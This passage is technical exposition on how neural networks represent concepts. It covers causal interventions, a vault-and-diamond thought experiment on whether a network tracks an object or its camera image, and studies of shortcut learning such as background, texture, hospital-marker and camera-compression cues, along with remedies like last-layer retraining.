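The third test is to intervene on the network's internal state and watch the output. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on one input, copy some of its activations, and paste them into a run on another input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a more selective version called an *interchange intervention*. Researchers first transform the activations so that the variable of interest has its own coordinates. They then replace those coordinates with the ones from the other run and reverse the transformation. If the output changes as it would had only that variable changed, the network uses the state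 in the expected way.

On ordinary nights, this test has the same ambiguity as the definition. If we copy a state from a night with an empty pedestal into a night with a diamond, and the output changes to "diamond absent", the state could represent either the diamond or the picture. A better test would copy the state from a night when the diamond is gone, a photograph of it covers the lens, and an earlier frame shows the thief. The output should then change to "diamond absent" if the state tracks the diamond, and stay the same if it tracks what the camera currently shows.

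The transformation has to be simple here too. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently complicated transformation can match any network to any algorithm. They got perfect matching scores for language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. The task was to identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. As training went on, simpler transformations became sufficient, which suggests that the simplicity of the match is informative about the network.

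Another problem is that an intervention can produce activations the network would never produce naturally. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius *r* around the origin. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the origin and therefore outside the circle. The later layers may ignore the difference, or they may produce the expected output through a pathway they do not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that, in a real network, we do not know which interventions succeeded for the right reason.

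Interventions are still useful despite these problems, but a small change that keeps the activations realistic is better evidence than a large one. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, removing the shared features took away an average of only 5.7% of the size of the activations, and the model still answered every question with "True" or "False".

### Worlds that give the same data

No choice of test can overcome the problem of the perfect fake, and the proof is short. Suppose that two states of the world, *w*₁ and *w*₂, give exactly the same data:

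α(*w*₁) = α(*w*₂).

Applying the same function *f* to both sides gives

*f*(α(*w*₁)) = *f*(α(*w*₂)).

The output and the activations at every layer are therefore the same in both worlds, so no probe can find a difference. If the network uses random numbers, each possible output has the same probability in both worlds.

Under the definition above, the two routes to *M* therefore cannot agree in both worlds if *w*₁ contains a diamond and *w*₂ contains a perfect fake, because the jeweller gives a different answer in each world and the route through the network gives the same answer in both. So a claim that a layer models the diamond can hold only for a limited range of worlds. Li and colleagues allow for this by calling a model *local* if it works only for some states of the world.

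To keep the calculation simple, suppose that over 1,000 nights at a vault, every real picture of the diamond is identical and the thieves' fake image matches it pixel for pixel.

| Number of nights | In the vault | In the picture |
|---:|---|---|
| 900 | diamond | diamond |
| 95 | no diamond | no diamond |
| 5 | no diamond | diamond |

"There is a diamond" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both true or both false on 995 of the 1,000 nights. The camera shows a diamond on 905 nights, and the diamond is there on 900 of them, so the chance of a diamond when the camera shows one is 900/905, or about 99.4%.

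A network that sees only the picture must output the same probability, *q*, on all 905 nights. A common loss for training such a network on the jeweller's labels is

−900 log *q* − 5 log(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when 900/*q* = 5/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 900/905. No function of the picture can give a higher chance on the nights with a true image than on the five nights with a false one. More training on the same kind of data would only make the estimate of *q* more precise.

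If a person watching the screen supplied the labels instead, all 905 nights would be labeled "diamond present", and the best value of *q* would be 1. Better labels would therefore make the network slightly less confident. But if the owner sounds an alarm only when the output falls below 50%, both networks would miss the same five thefts.

### What action records and memory change

The owner can help by giving the network data that differ between the two kinds of night. The proposed actions that Christiano and colleagues' predictor receives can be such data. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a short follow-up to their report, describes a screen showing a diamond that is placed in front of the camera. If the vault's own devices put the screen there, the proposed actions would reveal it even when the video looked perfect.

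Suppose the vault's action record shows a screen moving into place on four of the five nights with a false image, and never on an honest night. On those four nights, the network can now put the chance of a diamond at zero. On the other 901 nights that show a diamond, the chance rises to 900/901, or about 99.9%. If the fifth thief brought their own screen and left no trace in the record, the proof still applies to that night.

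Memory can help in the same way. Suppose an earlier frame shows someone at the pedestal on all five nights with a false image, and on 20 nights with a true image, when a guard dusts the pedestal. A network that retains the earlier frame can put the chance of a diamond at 20/25, or 80%, if there was a visitor, and at 100% if there wasn't. A network that receives only the latest frame has to give 900/905 in both cases.

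*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) calls this kind of memory a *belief state*, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world and changes after every action and observation. A history can contain far more information than any one reading. For some smoothly changing systems with *n* dimensions, a theorem by Floris Takens shows that 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to recover an equivalent picture of the whole system. The theorem probably doesn't apply to a vault with thieves in it, but a short sequence of frames can still reveal things that the last frame does not.

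The proof still applies to an agent with memory, because its data are then its whole history. Rosas and colleagues compare the situation to a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that supplies its experiences. However intelligent it is, an agent cannot distinguish two worlds if they would give it the same observations, with the same probabilities, after every possible sequence of actions.

Some researchers consider memory essential to representation. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, wanted a measure that would give no credit to a camera, since its sensor input fully determines its internal state. They therefore counted only the information that internal states hold about the world beyond what the sensors currently provide. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different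 substrates for artificial intelligence*, use *W* for the world, *B* for the internal states and *S* for the sensor data. In standard notation, the measure is

I(*W*; *B* | *S*) = H(*B* | *S*) − H(*B* | *S*, *W*),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about *B* once we know the quantities after the bar. In an ordinary network without memory, the sensor data fix every internal state. Both terms are then zero, so the measure is zero too.

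In the vault, the measure can never exceed the uncertainty that remains after we see the picture. Each night, our uncertainty about whether the diamond is there is about 0.47 bits before we see the picture and averages about 0.045 bits afterwards. Even a network with a perfect action record could therefore score no more than about 0.045 bits for its information about the diamond. That information would include every theft the camera missed, so a low score doesn't mean that the extra information is unimportant.

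Marstaller and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agents had a gap in their vision, so they needed to remember earlier readings to judge a block's size and direction. Over 10,000 generations of simulated evolution, the agents improved and the measure rose. After allowing for current sensor readings, their internal states held more information about the world as it was two steps earlier than about its current state. Better agents also tended to score higher on the measure in one of the two kinds of network tested, but not in the other.

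This is good evidence that the measure detects useful memory, but it doesn't show whether a concept stands for an object. Every memoryless image classifier scores zero, including one that passes all three tests for tracking a tumour over a wide range of scanners. A network could get a positive score by remembering a camera fault. If we counted the full history of inputs as sensor data, a deterministic network with memory that always started in the same state would also score zero.

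Inside a network, a concept of the diamond and a concept of its picture are both functions of the data, but experiments can settle which hidden variable the computation tracks as the inputs vary. Suppose that a visitor in an earlier frame, an entry in the action record and a reflection at the edge of a false image all change the same internal state, and that changing this state directly changes the output. If harmless visitors and flickers have much less effect, the state more plausibly tracks the missing diamond than any single cue. If each cue affects the output separately and a new kind of theft has no effect, the network has probably learned a list of warning signs.

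## Shortcuts: the wrong object and the camera's own trace

Image classifiers often rely on *shortcuts*, cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label should name. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Instead it used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

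Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. Engineers usually test on a random part of their data that they held back from training. The stars and moons in that part are still in their usual places, so a rule about location does as well as a rule about shape. Geirhos and colleagues therefore call a rule a shortcut if it does well on held-back data of the same kind but fails on data that differ systematically. The link between location and label is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the training data, but being a star doesn't cause a shape to be in the top right corner.

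Shortcuts can arise at different points in the chain from the world to the image file, though researchers usually discuss them all together. Suppose a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water around them. The water is in front of the camera, like the bird, so the classifier has picked the wrong distal object. Now suppose the waterbird photographs all came from a website that compresses its files heavily, and the classifier recognises them by the compression. It has picked a proximal trace, which corresponds to nothing at the lake. We can tell these cases apart by asking whether the cue would be removed by changing the scene, such as by draining the lake, or by changing the file format.

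The first classifier would misclassify a duck on a lawn, whichever camera took the picture, while the second would fail when the website changed its software, even if the pictures still showed every duck on a pond.

A network that relies on water might be tracking lakes very well, or it might be responding to any large blue area in the picture. Most studies of backgrounds don't check which, so a network's reliance on water doesn't show that its concepts are confined to the sensory data.

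### Backgrounds and bystanders

The best-known example is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial image-recognition service on three photographs of cows. It labelled the one in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two by the sea. Three photographs are enough to illustrate the problem but too few to show how common it is.

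Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that biologists set up in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and at nine new locations with much the same animals. The network misclassified 19.06% of the animals at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. When they cropped the pictures tightly around the animals, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%.

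Cropping helped a great deal, so the scenery probably mattered. But the error rate at new locations was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones, and the scenery may not be the only reason. Each camera stayed in one place, and some used infrared light while others used a white flash, so a new location meant both a new background and a new camera. The experiment shows that the network relied on something particular to each location, but not whether that was in the scene or the camera. Researchers still use these pictures, and the ambiguity remains. *WildIng* (2026), which uses them alongside pictures from the African savanna to test a wildlife model, notes that the specific camera models are unknown.

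*Waterbirds*, a benchmark that shows most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land, gives clearer evidence about backgrounds. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) report in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* that a standard network with ordinary training classifies 91.6% of the pictures correctly on average, but only 70.8% in the worst combination of bird and background. They cut out each bird, used an image generator to draw four new backgrounds for it, and trained the network to give the same bird similar activations against all of them. After further training that emphasised the worst combination, accuracy there rose to 92.5%. Retraining only the last layer of a network trained in the ordinary way does almost as well.

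Such shortcuts also appear in newer kinds of network. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) mapped how visual concepts influence one another inside three such networks, including CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions. To check the maps, they removed the ten concepts with the strongest influence on each of 50 ImageNet classes. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while removing random concepts did not lower it. They also used the maps to find and suppress shortcuts, and outperformed earlier methods by 11.0% on the Waterbirds benchmark.

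Large collections of web pictures probably teach models many associations that nobody thought to look for. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searched for them in five models that score how well a picture matches a piece of text. The researchers' program captions every picture in a collection, then checks which things the captions mention more often among a model's best matches for a query than in the whole collection. For the query "good", a model called AIMv2 favoured smiling faces. When the researchers compared the associations for "person" across two sets of photographs, 14 of 15 went in the same direction. The method finds wrong objects and properties, such as a smile, but misses proximal traces, such as those of a compression setting, because captions are unlikely to mention them.

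Robots have similar trouble. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four general-purpose robot models on simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each task, then scattered three to five irrelevant objects on the table. The success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 94% to 61% on a stacking task. Another model's fell from 75% to 18% on a kitchen task. Training π0.5 to direct its attention to the robot and the relevant objects raised its success rate with clutter to 88%. The researchers mention camera artefacts as another possible shortcut, but they tested only extra objects. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the objects were unfamiliar, not because the models relied on a cue that had predicted success in the demonstrations.

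### The right object and the wrong property

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether networks recognise objects by shape or by surface texture. They used a program to repaint photographs of objects with the textures of other objects, producing 1,280 pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks then sorted the pictures into 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard image network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

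An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so a network that relies on it responds to the right object but the wrong property. This is the vertical problem that also came up with the toad. Experimenters found that rats that had seemed to have surprisingly good colour vision in a maze were smelling the paint, so they too were responding to the wrong property of the right walls.

But texture can also mean something much closer to the input. The 2018 study defines it as a statistical pattern in a region of the image. One of the networks it tested can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignores how distant parts fit together. Its top five guesses still included the right answer for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. A pattern that small is hard to describe as an elephant's skin, and it may be better to say that the network matched pieces of the picture.

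The preference for texture depended on the training data. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. All four original networks date from 2015 or earlier, so their percentages don't show how strongly current models favour texture.

### Hospitals and their X-rays

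The distinction between wrong objects and traces is harder to apply in medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana. A network that could identify which hospital an X-ray came from would therefore have a lot of information about the chance of pneumonia without using any evidence from the lungs.

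The study scored each network by its chance of ranking a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A rule that used only the patient's hospital scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data. A network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. So much of its apparent skill came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. The same network scored 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

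To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the two training hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on new patients from those two hospitals but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the difference in rates caused the shortcut.

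Networks could identify the hospital from the X-ray alone more than 99.9% of the time for both NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that appears on some hospitals' scans. The token is a physical object, but staff place it in the path of the X-rays as part of making the image, so it is both a wrong object and part of the observation process. It would disappear if the room or the procedure changed.

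Early attempts to detect COVID-19 from X-rays had even worse data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical training set. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific articles and websites, while all 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on this set lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

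DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to find out what the networks used. X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and its style differed between the sources. Swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones up to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The letter is another physical marker, and the position of the collarbones depends on both how the patient stood and how staff took the picture. Heat maps suggested that the networks also used arrows that an author had drawn on a published figure. The arrows are a clearer case of a proximal trace, because they were not in the room when the X-ray was taken.

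Neither testing at a new hospital nor cropping the images rules out every shortcut. Networks could detect a patient's sex in both the old and the new data, and if one sex had more infections everywhere, a network could exploit that without finding any sign of disease. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks still learned differences between data sources after researchers had cropped out everything but the lungs. One hypothesis in the study is that a COVID-19 ward may use its own X-ray machine, which leaves a recognisable signature on every image. That signature would be a trace in the strict sense.

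Large general-purpose models still have these problems. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that was told to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the concepts that most influenced its answers was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These are real objects attached to the patients, but they are the wrong objects for the task, and they are there because a doctor already suspected a problem.

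### Traces that nobody can see

Some cues in an image file come from the camera itself rather than from the scene or the procedure around it. Ramos and colleagues used probes to recover compression settings and camera makers from networks' activations, and also tested whether this information affects recognition. They photographed 730 objects and scenes from the same angle with two cameras, a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. A network had to match each photograph to the other picture of the same thing. Every network did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the photograph it was matching. Some that had been nearly perfect fell below 85%.

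Networks that learn from captions were the most affected and self-supervised ones the least. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this difference was related to *augmentation*, randomly altering training pictures, but could not determine why networks carried the traces at all. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the traces are shortcuts. People photograph and process different subjects in different ways, so a trace of the camera helps to predict the subject.

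They use two measures, one for what the activations carry and one for whether it interferes with recognition. The first is *metadata prediction*, the accuracy of a linear probe for a fact about how someone took or processed the picture. The second is *semantic distraction*. To measure it for compression, they classify a test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar activations and taking the most common label among them. They do this under two conditions. In one, training pictures of the correct class share the test picture's compression setting and all the others have a different setting. In the other, the wrong classes share it and the correct class doesn't. If the accuracies are *A*₁ and *A*₂, the distraction is

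|*A*₁ − *A*₂|.

A network that ignored compression would score zero on distraction, because the photographs show the same things in both conditions. For cameras, distraction is the corresponding difference in success on Ramos and colleagues' matching task.

The researchers first checked whether compression and class are associated in real training data. They used Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For JPEG settings and classes, it was 0.047 in the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Both values are low, but networks trained on the larger version carried more information about compression and were more distracted by it. This comparison only suggests that the stronger association is the cause, because the networks' training also differed slightly and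 the datasets differ in other ways.

### Planting the correlation

A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour to get 22 compression settings. They randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes, so each setting covered about 45 classes. Then they recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with some probability and a random setting otherwise. Raising this probability from 0 to 100% raised Cramér's V from about 0 to about 1 without changing the objects in the pictures.

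When compression was unrelated to class, a probe could barely identify the compression setting, and did worse than on a network trained on the original ImageNet. As the correlation grew stronger, both metadata prediction and distraction increased. Accuracy on the original test pictures hardly changed at first but fell under strong correlations. On test pictures with the same planted settings, accuracy rose because the shortcut still worked.

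Networks trained with planted compression also encoded more information about resizing, the camera's maker and its lens opening, although the researchers had manipulated none of these. The networks had apparently become more sensitive to fine detail in the pixels, not just to JPEG compression. Planting correlations with image size gave similar results, as did using other network designs.

All the networks carried a lot of information about compression after the second of their five blocks of layers, and more after the third. This information then declined in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept increasing in the one trained with strong planted correlations. The first network therefore detected the trace but largely discarded it before the output, while the second kept it, as we would expect if it relied on the trace to choose a class.

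ImageNet puts each picture in one of a fixed set of classes, but many networks learn from captions instead, so Stojnić and colleagues also studied Re-LAION-2B, a collection of web pictures with captions. About 40 million of its pictures record the camera's settings. A program sorted their captions into 6,238 topics, and the settings varied with the topic. For example, pictures of football were taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million pictures. The first was a random sample, in which the association between topics and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.255. They chose the second to strengthen the association, to 0.396, and the third to weaken it, to 0.166.

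Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were consistently more affected by the camera's trace and worst at recognising objects. Those trained on the set with the weakest association were usually the least affected and the best at recognition. The probes gave less clear results, so this data provides better evidence that networks used the camera's trace than of how much of it they encoded.

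A network can pick up the trace even when no camera took its training pictures. The researchers trained a network on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, all compressed in the same way. A probe on this network identified the JPEG setting of test pictures 29.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The generator may have reproduced the traces found in its own training pictures along with their subjects.

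Some augmentations reduce the problem. Blurring the training pictures made networks much less sensitive to compression and other processing, but had little effect on their sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both sensitivities substantially. DINOv2, one of the least sensitive large image models, was trained with the same combination. Another remedy adds one linear layer to the finished network and adjusts the layer to make a probe as bad as possible at identifying the compression setting. The table compares the remedies on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet.

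| Remedy | JPEG setting identified (%) | Objects classified correctly (%) | Distraction by JPEG (points) | Distraction by camera (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37.3 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Blur, colour changes and grey | 30.7 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Added layer | 31.2 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

In the first row, the ordinary network's accuracy changed by only 2.7 points, even when the researchers set every picture's compression to help or to mislead it. The network must rely mostly on something else, though that could include backgrounds and textures as well as objects.

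### Why a simpler cue can win

Stojnić and colleagues attribute the preference for traces to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to rely on features that are easy to learn. They cite a 2020 study by Shah and colleagues, which found that networks can depend mainly on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicts the label better.

A short calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a network gives probability *q* to the correct label, and its loss is −log *q*. If *q* comes from a score *s* by the usual formula *q* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), then the slope of the loss with respect to the score is

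−(1 − *q*).

The size of the slope determines how strongly that example changes the weights. It is 0.5 at the start, when *q* is 0.5, but falls to 0.01 if the network quickly learns a shortcut that raises *q* to 0.99. The example then does fifty times less to train the network on anything else, including the object's shape. Examples where the shortcut fails still have a strong effect, but a dataset with few ducks on lawns may not contain enough of them.

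Whether a feature is simple to use depends on the network. The one that classified stars and moons by location connected every pixel directly to the next layer, which makes location easy to use. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

So simplicity bias favours features that are easy to detect, whether they belong to the world or to the sensory data. Compression is easy to detect because it leaves small patterns in the pixels, which early layers can pick up. Grass and water are in the world, and they are also easy to detect because they cover large areas with regular colours and textures. Some traces, however, are hard to detect. Ramos and colleagues found that the method used to resize a picture was the hardest kind of processing for probes to identify. We should therefore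 expect networks to favour traces over the object when the traces are easier to detect, which is common but not inevitable.

### Is it only poor data?

Shortcuts may reflect poor data rather than a tendency of networks to represent traces. The experiments strongly support this explanation. Repainting ImageNet reversed the preference for texture, equalising pneumonia rates across hospitals removed the advantage of recognising the hospital, and random compression left almost nothing for a probe to find. In each case, removing a correlation made the network stop relying on it, or rely on it much less.

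Careful collection helps as well. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks limited to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast, to search four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Both cues predicted the label in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but neither did in the three collections curated by medical professionals. Yet in another experiment, DeGrave and colleagues combined positive X-rays from one of those three, BIMCV, with negative ones from a different collection in the same region of Spain, and the resulting networks still did badly elsewhere. A collection can pass a test for known shortcuts and still introduce new ones when combined with other data.

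Networks are especially vulnerable to shortcuts when classifying rare classes. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a network trained on equal numbers of pictures per class with one trained on few pictures of some classes. Their heat maps were similar for common classes but differed much more for rare ones, where the highlighted area could shift to the background. One network based its "speedboat" output largely on the sea. A few photographs of speedboats are likely to have similar surroundings, so this supports the reply, although heat maps are only rough evidence of what a network uses.

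But more data of the same kind may not help. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* makes this point about X-rays and recommends less biased data instead. Geirhos and colleagues add that even very large datasets contain systematic biases. In the football pictures, for example, the subject is linked to the camera's settings because photographers use long lenses for distant players, not because the pictures were collected carelessly. A dataset without this correlation would be less like the pictures people actually take.

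The planted compression settings allow a closer test of whether networks tend to rely on traces rather than objects. Even if the setting correlated perfectly with class, it could only narrow 1,000 classes down to about 45. It therefore supplied at most log₂ 22, or about 4.5, of the roughly 10 bits needed to identify a class, while the objects in the photographs could in principle supply nearly all of them. Given how incomplete the compression cue was, it is surprising that activations in the two classes the researchers plotted separated almost entirely by compression and hardly at all by class.

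It still doesn't prove a preference for traces. The network was imperfect at recognising objects, so compression gave it extra information, and any learner minimising loss on that data would have used it. Demonstrating a preference would require a trace and an object that predict the label equally well and are equally easy to learn, and none of these experiments meets both conditions. The best-supported view is that correlations in the data make shortcuts available and that ease of learning helps determine which ones a network uses. Neither factor favours traces as such, but cameras leave many easily learned cues in every picture.

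A remedy for one trace seems to work on others too. When Stojnić and colleagues trained their extra layer against compression alone, networks also became less sensitive to other processing and to differences between cameras. Several of the most sensitive networks then did better on unfamiliar images, including sketches, although DINOv2 sometimes did worse. Reliance on the wrong object is harder to remove in this general way, because a blurred photograph of a duck still shows the lake. Yadav and colleagues had to replace the backgrounds, which required another program that could already find the bird.

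## When the labels fit two concepts equally well

A network that relies on the wrong cue may still have learned the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of the birds had the expected background. On the combination of bird and background it handled worst, the network classified 73.8% of test pictures correctly. When the same birds were shown against plain grey, its accuracy on the kind of bird it handled worse was 93.7%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could recognise birds almost as well as the second, but a misleading background often affected its answer more than the bird did.

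"Outweighed" is nearly literal here. The researchers found that the score such a network gives a picture is roughly the sum of the scores it gives the bird alone and the background alone. When they reversed the task and trained a network to name the background, it used the bird as a shortcut. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 77.4%, and rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds. This counts against the idea that networks simply prefer backgrounds.

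### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier determines how much each activation in the previous layer counts towards the output. Kirichenko and colleagues replace this layer and freeze the rest of the network. They train the new layer on a small set of pictures, about 500 for Waterbirds, with equal numbers from every group so that the background no longer predicts the bird. Like a probe, the new layer is a linear classifier, but its prediction becomes the network's output.

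They also tried the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell whether someone has blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because blond men make up only 1% of the pictures.

| Network | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
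| With a new last layer | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Ordinary training without exceptions | 31.9 | 96.0 | 21.7 | 95.2 |
| The same, with a new last layer | 89.9 | 94.3 | 89.0 | 91.6 |

"Without exceptions" means the researchers removed the groups that break the correlation, such as blond men, before they trained the network. Only the new last layer learned from those groups, yet it did about as well as before. Average accuracy falls on Waterbirds because the background is a useful clue in most pictures.

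Many other methods train the whole network to resist shortcuts. A leading one, group DRO, concentrates training on the group that currently has the highest loss. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds. Group DRO scored 90.6% in the worst group and ordinary training 68.8%. With a new last layer on each network, group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%, so group DRO's advantage had come from a better last layer rather than a better representation of birds. With larger pretrained networks, ordinary training followed by a new last layer reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

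On these benchmarks, the errors come mainly from which features the output uses rather than which features the network has learned. The test on grey backgrounds makes this more convincing than a probe alone would, because the original output already depended on the bird on those backgrounds.

However, Waterbirds is weak evidence about what biased labels teach, because a network trained on ImageNet has already learned features of birds. Izmailov and colleagues gave a new last layer to such a network, which had never trained on Waterbirds, and it scored 88.2% in the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. On Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training pictures, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 85.0%, which is much better evidence that a network can learn the intended concept while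 relying on another.

Retraining also needs someone to supply enough labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. Some earlier work had suggested that a new last layer helps even if its training data have the same imbalance as the original data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that this had to do with how activations bunch together during training, but their experiments didn't support the idea. They found a large improvement when the new data had a better balance of groups than the original data, and none when the balance was the same.

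The shortcut may survive even with such cases. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin in which nearly half the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. A new last layer raised accuracy on malignant cases without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign cases without one from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the nodes that the new layer relied on highlighted the lesion when it was alone but the patch when there was one, and reweighting nodes cannot separate two concepts that share a node like this.

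Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, looked for the part of the network where shortcuts arise. They trained some blocks of layers on data with a shortcut and the other blocks on clean data, then measured how much each block reduced accuracy. No single block accounted for the loss. Early layers reduced accuracy mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing features that would have been useful on clean data. So the intended concept often survives training with a shortcut, but not always intact. Results on texture are similar. Training only a new last layer on repainted ImageNet raised the share of choices made by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, far less than training the whole network on those pictures did.

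### When no label separates them

Training a new last layer to separate two concepts requires labelled examples where they disagree, and sometimes there are none. Suppose the vault's owner collects labelled recordings during a year without thefts or camera faults. "There is a diamond" and "the camera shows a diamond" then both match every label. This is *complete correlation*, where two concepts agree on every labelled example but would disagree on some cases the network may meet later.

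The owner's task is now *underspecified*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use this word for a training procedure that could return many different networks with equally good results on held-back data of the same kind. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, write the set of acceptable solutions as

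{*f* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *ε*},

where *L*(*f*) is the average loss of a solution *f* on data like the training data, and *ε* is a small tolerance. Both readings of the owner's labels belong to this set. Since the loss can't choose between them, other things will, such as which one is easier to learn.

Chance can also decide which concept a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging and language tasks, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The networks did equally well on ordinary held-out data, but their results differed when the test conditions changed. Two vault networks with the same training data and accuracy might therefore react differently to a photograph in front of the lens.

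More data helps if exceptions are rare but can still appear in the sample. If five nights in every 1,000 have a false image, a random sample of 100 nights has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing none, and a sample of 1,000 nights has a chance below 1%. But if the owner records only while a trusted guard stands beside the camera, even a million nights will contain no false images, and both concepts will have the same loss on all of them.

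A theft may leave plenty of evidence in the recording here, unlike a perfect fake, but the network could not have learned from the labels that this evidence matters. Complete correlation also differs from cases where the shortcut predicts the labels better than the intended concept does. D'Amour and colleagues mention photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate classifier for that data has to use the ink.

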